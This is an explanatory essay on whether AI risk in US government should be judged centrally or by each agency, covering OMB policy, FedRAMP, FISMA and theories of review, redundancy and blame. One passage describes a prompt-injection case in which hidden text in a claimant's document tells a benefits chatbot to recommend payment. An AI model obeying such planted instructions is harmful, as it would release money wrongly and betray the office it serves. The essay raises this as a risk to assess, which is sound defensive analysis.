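# Central and agency-level judgment of AI risk in government

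## Who decides whether a government may use an AI system

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft letters, search records, screen job applicants and help decide who receives a benefit. Before an office uses such a system, somebody has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. In a central decision, one body makes that judgment for the whole government, and it applies to every department regardless of how each uses the system. In an agency-level assessment, the organization that will run the system judges the risk of its own use. Most real arrangements combine the two, often in different ways for different kinds of risk.

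### Product risk and use risk

A labor department might use the same commercial chatbot, under the same contract, in two offices. The press office uses it to draft a press release about a training scheme. The benefits office gives it a claimant's file and asks whether the claimant qualifies for unemployment benefit, and a caseworker sees the answer while deciding the claim. An editor will probably notice a wrong figure in the draft release, and at worst the department publishes a correction. A wrong answer about the claimant may cause them to miss a rent payment, and they may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

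Some of the risk comes from the product itself. If the supplier stores users' text on a badly protected server, or the model tends to invent facts, every agency that uses the product has the problem. The rest comes from the use case, meaning one agency's particular use of the system. It depends on who is affected, how much an error would harm them, and whether the person checking the output has the time and knowledge to catch a mistake.

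The same chatbot can pose very different risks in the two jobs, as some invented figures show. Suppose it makes a serious error in one answer out of fifty, and human checkers catch three errors in four. A press office that uses it to draft 200 releases a year gets four faulty drafts and publishes one of them. A benefits office that runs 50,000 claims through it gets 1,000 faulty answers, and 250 people receive a wrong decision. This comparison is favourable to the benefits office, because it assumes that a model that writes fluent publicity is equally good at applying benefit rules.

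The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes policy for federal agencies, makes a similar distinction. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually cited as M-25-21, OMB defines "risks from the use of AI" as risks to the efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness or lawfulness of a decision or action. The definition excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that developers train a model on or that users enter into it. It includes risks from uses where the AI only informs a decision and a human oversees it, so the benefits chatbot is in scope even though the caseworker makes the final decision. It also includes cases where a system "silently declines to take an action", which people may not notice.

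Product risk is best understood as the risk an assessor can identify without knowing how a product will be used. Security falls only partly under product risk, because it also depends on the use. A leak from the same server does far more damage if it exposes a claimant's file, which may hold medical and bank details, than if it exposes a press release due out the next day. Connecting the chatbot to the claims database also opens a path for intruders that the press office's use does not. FedRAMP, the US program that reviews the security of cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result, therefore leaves part of the security judgment to the agency, which decides what information to process, which settings to use and which other systems to connect.

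### The possible arrangements

A government can combine the two levels of judgment in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | Who says yes or no | Risk the decision can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket approval | A central body, for every use of a product | Product risk |
| Blanket ban | A central body, for every use of a product or supplier | Product risk |
| Free agency judgment | Each agency, by its own standards | Both, as far as the agency can find out |
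| Agency judgment under central rules | Each agency, using questions and minimum safeguards set centrally | Both, as far as the agency can find out |
| Central review followed by agency review | A central body on the product, then each agency on its use | Product risk first, use risk second |

A blanket decision applies to both the press office and the benefits office. Approving a system because it suits the press office also lets the benefits office use it, which may be a wrongful approval, meaning permission for a use that somebody should have refused. Banning it to protect benefits claimants takes a harmless drafting tool from the press office, which is a wrongful refusal. Some things are still better decided centrally. A supplier's data center is equally secure whichever department rents space in it, so forty departments that each inspect it will pay forty times for the same finding.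 A blanket ban also loses little of value when the product risk is so grave that hardly any use is worthwhile, for example if the supplier passes everything users type to a hostile intelligence service.

Agencies have the opposite strengths. The benefits office knows its claimants, its caseload and its governing statute, but may know very little about the model. OMB allows an agency without access to the source code, the model or the data to test a high-impact system by querying it and observing the outputs, or by giving test data to the vendor and getting back the results. The second method makes the agency depend on the vendor, which has an interest in the outcome.

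Central rules also vary in how much they leave agencies to decide. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI uses supporting applicant evaluation and pre-offer quality control likely fall outside the category that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB's list of uses presumed to need extra safeguards includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are compatible, since OMB's presumption applies only where the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. But OPM's reading leaves a personnel office less to judge for itself and less reason to examine a use closely.

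OMB has also shifted some judgment to agencies. Two earlier memoranda required agencies to obtain a statement about secure development practices from a software producer before deploying its products. OMB withdrew this government-wide requirement in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint that the old policy had diverted agencies from "developing tailored assurance requirements". The requirement covered software in general, and the argument against it is the standard one for agency discretion, that a uniform test can take up effort an agency would otherwise spend on its own risks.

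A central body can inform agencies that are mostly free to judge AI risk themselves. GovRAMP lists products that have gone through its security program and flags those that contain AI. It also gives buyers a set of questions and tells them to use whichever fit their data, use case and risk tolerance.

Agencies also need to know when to assess risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes M-25-21 as more flexible and agency-driven than the Biden administration's policy. It also reports that, in an older problem, agencies and vendors struggle to tell at what stage of a purchase they should assess risk, with AI guidance added to procurement rules. An agency that waits until it has signed the contract may discover that the tool is unsuitable for the benefits office only after paying for it.

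### The American institutions

Under memorandum M-25-21, OMB sets the rules civilian agencies use to judge AI but does not approve individual systems. It prescribes minimum safeguards for the most consequential uses, collects yearly inventories of how agencies use AI, and chairs a council of their AI officers. The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, which other policies govern.

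The General Services Administration (GSA) provides centralized procurement and shared services for the government (GSA, 2025). It negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, and it houses FedRAMP. A product's place on a GSA contract lets agencies buy it but doesn't determine how they may use it.

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for information security. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Federal agency responsibilities*, requires protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The duty also covers systems that a contractor operates for the agency. The agency head delegates to the Chief Information Officer the authority to ensure compliance, and senior officials must assess the risk to the systems under their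 control and periodically test the protections.

Agencies formally carry out much of this duty through the authorization to operate (ATO). The National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a *security authorization to operate* as a management decision by a senior federal official to let an information system run and "to explicitly accept the risk" that remains once agreed controls are in place. FedRAMP instructs agencies to authorize the agency system that uses a cloud service, with its particular data, settings and connections, and never to issue an ATO for the service alone. If the labor department's press office and benefits office use the same chatbot on separate systems, the department must therefore decide whether to authorize each system.

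People have long confused the ATO with FedRAMP's own approval, partly because FedRAMP used to call that approval an "authorization" too. In January, FedRAMP (2026) proposed new designations to separate the two. The rules that followed use the term "certification", and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) attributes this change to the same wish to avoid confusion. The rules require every agency to complete its own ATO process for a system that uses a certified service, but the agency may demand extra security material from the provider only if it has a demonstrable need (FedRAMP, 2026). In practice, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026), a cloud provider that wins a contract should be ready to hand over security and privacy documents so that the department can decide whether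 the service may operate in its environment.

OMB also requires every agency to have a Chief AI Officer, a newer post. The agency head may give the title to an existing official, such as the Chief Information Officer, who has significant expertise in AI. The officer keeps the agency's inventory of AI uses, sets up the process for deciding which of them need extra safeguards, and can waive a safeguard in writing, but does not necessarily approve each use. OMB wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to assess and accept the risk, which places the decision close to both the people who know the work and those who want the tool.

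### Who assesses, who decides and who bears the consequences

Arguments about "central approval" often treat three questions as one: who examines the system, who has the power to approve it, and who is harmed or held responsible if the decision is wrong. Each question has a different answer for the benefits chatbot.

Several parties assess the chatbot, but department officials decide whether the benefits office may use it. An independent firm tests the supplier's security, and FedRAMP reviews the evidence. If the chatbot's output is a principal basis for benefits decisions, department staff must write an impact assessment, and a colleague who had no part in developing the system must review it. One official signs the ATO, and the same official or another signs to accept the risk of the AI use. OMB requires whoever accepts the risk to see the reviewer's comments, but not to agree with them.

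By NIST's definition, the official who grants an ATO accepts risk to the agency and also to "individuals, other organizations, and the Nation". In the benefits office, the official therefore accepts a risk that the claimant will bear. The claimant has no say in that decision, and any protection comes afterwards. OMB requires agencies to give people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

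In *Federal Agencies*, FedRAMP says it is neither an oversight nor an enforcement body, but warns agency officials that failing to follow its processes exposes them to audits by OMB, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. FedRAMP says such audits have faulted agencies for following outdated processes or failing to adopt FedRAMP's. An official could avoid all of these procedural failures and still give caseworkers a chatbot that misreads the benefit rules.

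### What a security approval leaves open

Security reviewers check whether a system protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, meaning that outsiders can't read it, no one can alter it without permission, and users can get it when they need it. A draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) stated that FedRAMP authorization considers these properties and "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality", which it left to agencies to evaluate. The criteria FedRAMP (2025) later used to choose AI chat services for faster review cover matters such as access controls, data separation and demand from agencies, but not whether the services' answers are right.

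FISMA has the same limit, because every harm it lists follows from something unauthorized. That list doesn't cover the error when an authorized caseworker puts a proper question to a chatbot on an approved system and the chatbot misstates the income limit. No one has broken in, no data has leaked, and the system has stored and delivered the wrong answer unaltered.

Accuracy, fairness and lawfulness each depend on facts about the task, so better security testing would not establish them. To measure accuracy, the benefits office needs past claims with known correct outcomes, ideally including difficult ones. Fairness depends on who applies. A chatbot that handles standard employment histories well may fail seasonal workers, and an average over all claims can hide that failure. Lawfulness depends on the department's own statute, which might require individual reasons for a refusal or reserve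 the decision for an official. A central laboratory could run general tests of accuracy and bias, which would help an agency rule out poor products, but it could not judge whether a system was accurate, fair and lawful for a benefits office whose claims and law it had not studied.

There is some evidence that official attention leans toward technical risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 enacted and proposed federal documents for their coverage of 24 kinds of AI risk. System security, robustness and governance came up more often than most socioeconomic risks, and most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. The count measures attention only in documents about AI, so it leaves out general laws, including much of the law on benefits and discrimination that would protect the claimant.

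Some risks involve both a product's security and the way an agency uses it. For example, a claimant might upload a document with hidden text that instructs a benefits office's chatbot to recommend payment. OMB lists such manipulation among the causes of risk from the use of AI, and a security tester would consider it an attack. The tester can check whether the product resists known attacks of this kind. The benefits office knows whether claimants can upload documents, how much money a successful attack would release, and whether a caseworker reads the file before the payment goes out.

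## What organization theory says about error and blame

Anyone who decides whether an agency may use an AI system can make two kinds of error. They can approve a use they should have refused, such as a benefits-office chatbot that misreads the rules, or refuse one they should have approved, such as a drafting tool for the press office. Stricter reviewers wrongly approve fewer uses but wrongly refuse more, unless they also get better at telling good uses from bad. Almost any arrangement can look safe or efficient to someone who counts only one kind of error.

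### Reviewers in series and in parallel

An organization's errors depend on how it arranges its reviewers as well as on how good they are. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their hierarchy, a lower bureau examines every project and forwards the ones it accepts to a higher bureau, so a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In their polyarchy, two firms examine projects separately. A project that one firm rejects can still go to the other, so one acceptance is enough.

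If each reviewer accepts a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p². In the polyarchy, the first firm accepts it with probability p. If that firm rejects it, which happens with probability 1 − p, the other firm accepts it with probability p. The total is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). This exceeds the hierarchy's probability by 2p(1 − p), so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and also more bad ones. The difference equals the probability that the two reviewers disagree, because the arrangement matters only for disputed projects, which a polyarchy accepts and a hierarchy rejects.

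Suppose each reviewer accepts 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The hierarchy then accepts 64% of the good and 4% of the bad, and the polyarchy 96% and 36%. With 100 projects of each kind, and a bad project losing as much as a good one gains, both come out 60 ahead. If a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, the hierarchy is still ahead by 24 (64 gained, 40 lost), while the polyarchy is 264 behind. In the working paper that preceded the article, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) give the general condition. The polyarchy does better when

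αz₁p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α)z₂p₂(1 − p₂)

where α is the share of good projects, z₁ the gain from a good one, z₂ the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities that a single reviewer accepts each kind.

So far the reviewers are equally strict in both arrangements. When Sah and Stiglitz let them choose how strict to be, those in the polyarchy became stricter, because nobody rechecks their acceptances and some of the projects that reach them are another firm's rejects. In the hierarchy, the higher bureau rechecks what the lower one accepts, so both can be less strict. The hierarchy then does not necessarily stop more bad projects. In one case that they solve in full, the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer than half the projects are good, whereas with fixed strictness a worse mix of projects had favoured the hierarchy. A government that adds a second review should therefore expect the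 first reviewers to change their behaviour.

The strictness of two reviews in series also depends on the default. If agencies may use any product until two bodies agree to ban it, a bad product stays in use if either body fails to object. The reviews are then lenient, with the same results as a polyarchy.

Sah and Stiglitz had markets and bureaucracies in mind, and their two arrangements don't correspond exactly to agency-level and central decisions. A central body that decides alone provides only one review. FedRAMP's security review followed by an agency's own ATO is closer to their hierarchy. Their polyarchy fits a vendor who tries one agency after another until one buys. That model gives the probability that a bad product enters government somewhere, but not the number of agencies that will use it, because one agency's approval does not bind the rest.

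The formulas also assume that reviewers' judgments are independent, as Sah and Stiglitz state in a footnote. Multiplying p by p is correct only if the second reviewer is no more likely to accept a bad project after the first has accepted it.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how that can fail. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, used both kinds of error, launching an unsafe shuttle and holding back a safe one, to study NASA's administration before and after the accident. Requiring every unit to agree to a launch, a series arrangement, guards against launching an unsafe shuttle. Letting any one unit clear an obstacle, a parallel arrangement, guards against needless delay. NASA had several levels of launch review, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that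 engineers at the contractor, Thiokol, had opposed launching in such cold weather. Later reviewers can catch an earlier mistake only if they have the evidence or can find it themselves.

### What redundancy can and cannot do

In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau challenged administrators' long-held view that duplication between agencies is waste. He described a flight he had taken on which something went wrong with the rudder, and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. A commercial airliner, Landau wrote, is "a very redundant system", and that redundancy makes it reliable. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, quotes Landau's later arithmetic. If one system fails once in 100 times, two independent systems both fail once in 10,000 times, and three all fail once in a million. Landau thought the same could hold for overlapping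 antipoverty programs or intelligence services.

Landau's arithmetic doesn't carry over directly to approvals because it covers only one kind of failure, in which nobody delivers the service. An aircraft with two engines keeps flying if either works, but if either of two reviewers can approve a chatbot, the second one makes a wrongful approval more likely. Heimann's extension to two kinds of error makes the idea usable for approvals, since it separates the cases where a second reviewer helps from those where one does harm.

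Another of Landau's arguments suits AI better. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that in an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts, error could not be detected". If one office approves a chatbot for everyone, nobody has a second judgment to compare with it. But if 24 agencies examine it and 19 refuse, the other five have a good reason to look again, provided they hear about the refusals. Sah and Stiglitz discuss the same problem among firms, which could label rejected projects for others to see, but only at a cost.

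Redundancy also works less well when failures share a cause. In 1989, debris from a broken engine on a DC-10 cut the lines of all three of its hydraulic systems, even though each had its own pumps and fluid. Engineers call this a common cause failure. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states that no number of backups can bring the chance of total failure below the chance of the common cause. The equivalent among agencies is correlated error, where many agencies make the same mistake at once because they relied on the same judgment. Twenty-four agencies might all rely on the same vendor's test report, the same consultant, or the same central review.

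Jonathan Bendor, a student of Landau's, softened the independence requirement in *Parallel Systems* (1985). As Doran summarizes it, backups can improve reliability without being completely independent. An agency that reads the same vendor report as other agencies, but also tries the chatbot on fifty old claims, may still catch something they missed.

The political scientist Michael Ting raised a harder objection, that agencies choose how much effort to make. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models them as players in a game, whereas earlier writers had taken their behaviour as given. An agency that knows others are working on the same problem may leave the work to them. By Doran's account, Ting found that redundancy improved reliability only when each agency had a moderate chance of success and the effort took few resources. Adding agencies that shared the legislature's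 goals could even make the group less reliable, at least until many more were added. A thorough review of an AI system takes many resources, so Ting's result gives little reason to expect that agencies will repeat one that somebody else has already done.

### One unsafe product and 24 agencies

Some invented figures show how much independence matters. A vendor offers a product that is unsafe in every use, and 24 agencies want it. A central reviewer with a specialist staff wrongly approves it with probability 0.10. An agency that judges alone, with fewer specialists, wrongly approves it with probability 0.20. Every agency with permission uses the product.

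| Who reviews | Average number of agencies that use it | Chance that at least one does | Chance that all 24 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central body only | 2.4 | 10% | 10% |
| Each agency, independently | 4.8 | 99.5% | Almost zero |
| Central body, then each agency independently | 0.48 | Just under 10% | Almost zero |
| Central body, then agencies that defer to it | 2.4 | 10% | 10% |

For n agencies, a central error rate c and an agency error rate a, the average number of agencies affected by error is nc with the central body, na with the agencies and nca with the two in series. If the agencies are independent, at least one errs with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, and all err with probability aⁿ. The central average of 2.4 is a little misleading, because the central body is wrong for either all 24 agencies or none. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986),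 Sah and Stiglitz find a similar pattern in appointments, where the quality of managers varies more over time in a centralized system.

The central body does better on average here only because its error rate is lower. If agencies also erred one time in ten, the average would be 2.4 either way, and the choice would depend on how the harm adds up. If the danger is that the product lets an intruder into a network that all agencies share, one wrongful approval is enough to cause the harm, and 24 separate decisions make at least one such error likely. If the danger is instead that the product suddenly stops working, agencies that refused it can cover for those that did not, unless all 24 have it.

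The chance that all the agencies fail together is no longer near zero once they share a source of error. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the vendor's test report is misleading in a way that fools every agency that reads it, and that otherwise each agency errs independently one time in nine. Each agency's overall error rate is still 0.20 and the average is still 4.8. But now there is a 10% chance that all 24 use the product, as with a central decision, and a 95% chance that at least one does. The government pays for 24 reviews but still runs the main risk of relying on a single review, which is that every agency makes the same mistake.

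Series review performs best in the table because an agency must repeat the central mistake before any harm follows, and 0.10 × 0.20 is 0.02. If the two judgments are correlated, the probability that both are wrong is

ca + ρ√(c(1 − c)a(1 − a))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With these error rates it equals 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of 0.25 raises the figure to 0.05, which is worse than 0.02 but half the central body's error rate, as Bendor's point would lead one to expect. At the highest correlation these rates allow, two thirds, the agency repeats every central error and the figure is back at 0.10. Deference does the same more directly. If half the agencies review the product properly and the other half sign whatever the central body has approved, 1.44 agencies on average use the unsafe product, three times as many as with 24 proper reviews.

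A safe product gives the opposite result. If the central body and the agency each wrongly refuse a safe product 20% of the time, 64% of safe products pass both reviews (0.8 × 0.8) and 36% fail. A third such review would raise the failure rate to 49%. Deference helps in this case, because an agency that always follows a central approval adds no refusals of its own, and the refusal rate stays at 20%. People who want AI adopted quickly and people who worry about unsafe systems can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same deferential agency, even if both calculate correctly.

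### When the right answer depends on the use

In that example, the product was either safe for everyone or unsafe for everyone. Whether a general-purpose chatbot is safe usually depends on the use. Suppose each of the 24 agencies proposes one use, and the product suits 20 of them. The central body knows these totals but not which four uses are unsuitable. Each agency judges its own use, with a 10% chance of rejecting it if it is suitable and a 10% chance of approving it if it is not.

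| Decision | Expected errors | Cost if both errors cost the same | Cost if a wrongful approval costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket approval | 4 wrongful approvals | 4 | 40 |
| Blanket ban | 20 wrongful refusals | 20 | 20 |
| Agency judgment | 0.4 wrongful approvals and 2 wrongful refusals | 2.4 | 6 |

Agencies do better than the best blanket decision if their error rate, e, is low enough. When both kinds of error do equal harm, the best blanket decision is to approve all 24 uses, which produces four errors. Agencies make 24e errors, so they break even at an error rate of 16.7%. In general, suppose u of n uses are unsuitable and a wrongful approval does k times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Measured in wrongful refusals, the harm is ku under blanket approval, n − u under a ban, and e(ku + n − u) under agency judgment. With four unsuitable uses out of 24, a ban does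 less harm than blanket approval once k is above five. When k is ten, agencies do better than a ban if they are wrong less than a third of the time.

These figures make the agencies look better than they should in one respect, because they assume equal error rates in both directions. An office that wants a tool may judge it leniently. If agencies approved all 20 suitable uses and also half of the four unsuitable ones, they would make two errors, fewer than the 2.4 in the table. If a wrongful approval counts ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, those two errors would total 20, the same as banning the product outright. An agency's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it with dangerous uses.

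Assessments also cost money, and agency judgment needs 24 of them where a central decision needs one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the trade-off between better evaluation and its cost as part of the choice of organization. If a wrongful refusal costs an agency $100,000 in lost work and a wrongful approval costs the same, agency judgment avoids 1.6 errors compared with blanket approval, so the 23 extra assessments are worthwhile only if each costs less than about $7,000. If a wrongful approval costs ten times as much, the limit is about $61,000. A careful test on old benefit claims could easily cost more than $7,000. For low-stakes uses, then, a central decision may be the better choice even when agencies would judge somewhat more accurately.

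*Fiscal Federalism* (1972), by Wallace Oates, makes a well-known economic case for local decisions. It compares a central government that provides the same level of a public service everywhere with local governments that each choose their own. Its decentralization theorem holds that local choice is at least as efficient if the service costs the same to supply at either level and each locality's choice affects only its own residents. With agencies in place of localities and an approval in place of the service, the theorem describes the table with e set to zero and free assessments. The break-even error rate and the $7,000 limit measure how far reality can depart from Oates's conditions before a central decision is better. Spillovers further weaken the case for local decisions, because an agency that connects an insecure chatbot to a shared network imposes a risk on agencies that had no say.

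Critics of the theorem object that a central government need not treat everyone alike. Oates later answered that central officials often lack local information and face political pressure against giving some places more than others. This answer is weaker for AI, because a central body can see in advance that drafting press releases differs from deciding benefit claims and can write different rules for the two.

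The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the choice between rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule settles the content of the law before people act, while a standard leaves some of it to whoever applies the law later. "No agency may use this chatbot for benefit decisions" is a rule, and "use it only where the risk is acceptable" is a standard. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody must study the question first, but a standard takes more work each time somebody applies it. Rules therefore suit questions that come up often in the same form, and standards suit rare or unusual ones. The security of a shared data center warrants a rule, while a weather service's unusual forecasting model may not.

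Kaplow also pointed out that rules do not have to be crude. In the example with 24 uses, suppose a central body writes a rule that stops three of the four unsuitable uses and also, by mistake, one of the 20 suitable ones. It makes two errors, fewer than the agencies' 2.4, and no agency has to carry out a full assessment. If a wrongful approval counts ten times as much as a wrongful refusal, the rule's errors total 11 and the agencies' total 6, so agency judgment is again better. The one unsuitable use that the rule misses accounts for 10 of the 11. That use is probably also the hardest to describe in advance, which is an argument for combining a central rule with a duty on agencies to look for unsuitable uses that the rule missed.

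A rule about AI can also go out of date quickly. Kaplow sees an advantage in rules because the work of studying a question is done once and serves many later cases, but a new version of the model may arrive before there have been many. Agencies' assessments go out of date too, but agencies can revise them one at a time.

### Many hands

The discussion so far has treated errors only as quantities. When the benefits chatbot causes a claimant to lose a month's income, people will also want to know who is responsible. Many people will have contributed, from the supplier to the caseworker who relied on the chatbot's answer. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, used the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for the result.

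Thompson thinks the usual solutions, blaming the person at the top or the whole organization, both distort the idea of responsibility. In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) observes that a leader who ritually "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, and that the search for anyone else responsible often stops there. Blaming only the organization makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all. Thompson prefers to ask whether each person's action or omission helped cause the harm, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

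Thompson argues that failing to foresee a subordinate's exact mistake does not by itself excuse an executive, because some patterns of failure are so common that any competent official should expect them. The official who approved the benefits chatbot could not have known that it would misstate one claimant's income limit in March. But chatbots are known to invent facts, so the official should have asked how a caseworker would notice such an error.

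A central review adds another party to the decision and gives each side an excuse when something goes wrong. The central reviewer can say that it checked only security, and the agency can say that it relied on an official approval. A blanket central decision avoids some of this because it is clear who allowed the product, although an agency's staff can still use an approved product badly. Agency-level assessment makes the same organization responsible for both the decision and the use, but responsibility within a large department can still be spread across many people, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed.

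The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees separate two problems that Thompson's phrase covers. In their terms, responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome, and there is a responsibility void when nobody is responsible for the outcome at all. Fragmentation can be workable. If the central reviewer answers for leaks and the benefits office for wrong decisions, a claimant's lawyer knows whom to pursue. A void is more likely where the two tasks meet. If a claimant's document contains hidden instructions, for example, each reviewer might reasonably believe that the other had checked for them.

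Thompson proposes assigning responsibility for the design of the organization. After a failure, investigators should separate individual mistakes from structural defects. The government should then name particular people to monitor and change the structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame if a defect persists. Thompson admits the irony of solving a problem of too many hands by adding more. The overseers also need real power, since Thompson notes that those who know about a defect often cannot fix it. A Chief AI Officer who can stop risky uses of AI fits this role much better than one who only lists them.

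### Answering to somebody

Naming a responsible official is of little use if nobody can question them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. It does not have to impose the consequences itself; an audit office, for example, can expose a mistake and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

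Much of what governments call accountability falls short of this. Publishing a list of AI systems is transparency, which Bovens considers a precondition for accountability because it gives a forum something to ask about. But the official who compiled the list has not been held accountable if no auditor, committee or court ever reads it. Consulting the public before a decision is participation, which also doesn't require anyone to justify what they did.

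Central and agency decisions come before different forums. On Bovens's definition, this makes a central body easier for a legislature to hold to account, and an agency easier for the people its decisions affect. A legislative committee can examine a central body's single decision in an afternoon, and its criticism then affects every agency. The committee could not look closely at 24 agency assessments, so internal auditors and the courts will have to review most of those. A benefit claimant can appeal to a tribunal, which can order the agency to justify its decision and pay what it owes. The tribunal will rarely be able to summon the official who approved the chatbot for the whole government, and it may correct a thousand such cases without anyone reconsidering the approval.

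Bovens deliberately defined accountability narrowly because the word had come to mean good government in general. One drawback is that accountability in this sense mostly comes after the event, when the claimant may already have missed a rent payment. Bovens allows that the prospect of having to explain oneself can prevent mistakes, but which mistakes it prevents depends on which ones ever reach a forum.

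### Visible and invisible errors

Drug regulation is the standard example. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes much of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) behaviour to concern for its reputation. If the agency approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and the approval is on record, but the families of people who die because it delayed a drug may never learn that the drug existed. The Dangerous Economist's *Do FAA drone regulations illustrate the tradeoff* (2018) repeats a textbook's claim that 80,000 people died waiting for the FDA to approve the antibiotic Septra, but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. Even a sound figure would be an estimate of what might have happened, which is much harder to present to a committee than a list of poisoned patients.

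In the blog post, "Type I error" means approving a harmful drug, but Sah and Stiglitz use the term for rejecting a good project. Describing each error in plain words is therefore safer than using the label.

By Carpenter's reasoning about the FDA, a central body that approves AI for the whole government would also tend to refuse or delay approval. If a product it approved leaks millions of records, the failure is national news and the body's responsibility is clear. The hours that employees lose because they lack a good drafting tool are spread over thousands of offices. Inside an agency, a wrongful refusal is easier to see because the staff who asked for the tool work nearby and will complain.

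The analogy with drugs fits data leaks better than wrong answers. A claimant whom a chatbot has misjudged may not know that a chatbot was involved or that the decision was wrong, while the benefits office can see its backlog shrinking. Wrongly approving the chatbot is then the invisible error, and the same concern for reputation would make officials too willing to approve it. A reviewer who thinks mainly about reputation would therefore be strict about data security and relaxed about accuracy, whether in a central office or in the agency.

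Carpenter's research also shows that the FDA does not always lean towards delay. Drugs for diseases with well-organized patient groups and heavy press coverage tended to win approval faster, because those patients had made the harm from waiting visible. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a statutory deadline had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. Heimann's later book, *Acceptable Risks* (1998), describes agencies such as NASA and the FDA as under pressure from their political superiors both to promote a technology and to prevent any major accident with it. A central AI reviewer told to speed adoption is under the same two pressures and could err in either direction.

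In *The Blame Game* (2011), the public administration scholar Christopher Hood examines how officials arrange their work so that blame falls on others. Hood distinguishes managing how events are presented, moving formal responsibility to somebody else, and choosing procedures that leave little to criticize. Leaders at the center can move responsibility by delegating the decisions most likely to go wrong while keeping the popular ones. Agency officials can limit criticism by following a protocol or by doing what every other agency does, which Hood calls herding.

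Herding causes correlated error regardless of how competent officials are. An official who rejects a centrally approved product must justify the refusal, and will get little credit if the product would have failed. An official who wrongly accepts it has made the same mistake as 23 others and has an approval on file. Deference is therefore sensible for the official, but in the example of the unsafe product, it raises the government's risk from 0.02 per agency back up to 0.10. More training for agency reviewers would not help much, because they may already see the problem and have no reason to act on it.

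One weakness of Hood's account is that it can explain almost anything. If the center delegates a decision, it was avoiding blame, and if it keeps one, it wanted the credit. Delegation can also fail to protect a minister, since the public may blame the minister even when an agency made the decision. And fear of blame sometimes does good, as when an official who expects an audit tests a chatbot properly and records the results. Hood's account is easier to test against a rival explanation, that governments divide decisions according to who has the best information. In that case, agencies should get the uses whose risk depends on local facts, whether or not they are controversial. If governments are avoiding blame, they should give agencies the uses most likely to cause a scandal, including those that a central body is better placed to judge.

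## FedRAMP: one security review shared by many agencies

In 2010 OMB began requiring federal agencies to move their computing to the cloud where feasible, which meant renting servers and software from outside companies over the internet. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, agencies at first vetted the same services separately and sometimes interpreted the same security requirements differently. OMB set up FedRAMP in December 2011 so that all agencies could use one review of a service, an approach GSA calls "do once, use many times".

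FedRAMP was only partly centralized. On one of its two traditional routes, a single agency did the first government review, FedRAMP checked that agency's work, and other agencies then reused the review.

### The traditional process

A provider first had to place its service at one of three impact levels. Federal standards define these by how much damage a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do: limited at the low level, serious at the moderate level, and severe or catastrophic at the high level. Law enforcement, financial and health systems are typically at the high level. A lighter version of the low level exists for online software that stores no personal information. A chatbot that had passed only this lighter review might have suited the labor department's press office, but not its benefits office, where staff would enter claimants' files into the chatbot.

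GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the agency route, in which the provider then looked for a sponsor, an agency willing to review the service first. The provider wrote a system security plan describing the requirements for its system and the controls, or protective measures, in place or planned. It also hired an outside assessment firm recognized by FedRAMP, which agreed a test plan with the agency, tested the controls and reported the results. The provider drew up a schedule for fixing the weaknesses. The security plan, test plan, test report and schedule made up the security package.

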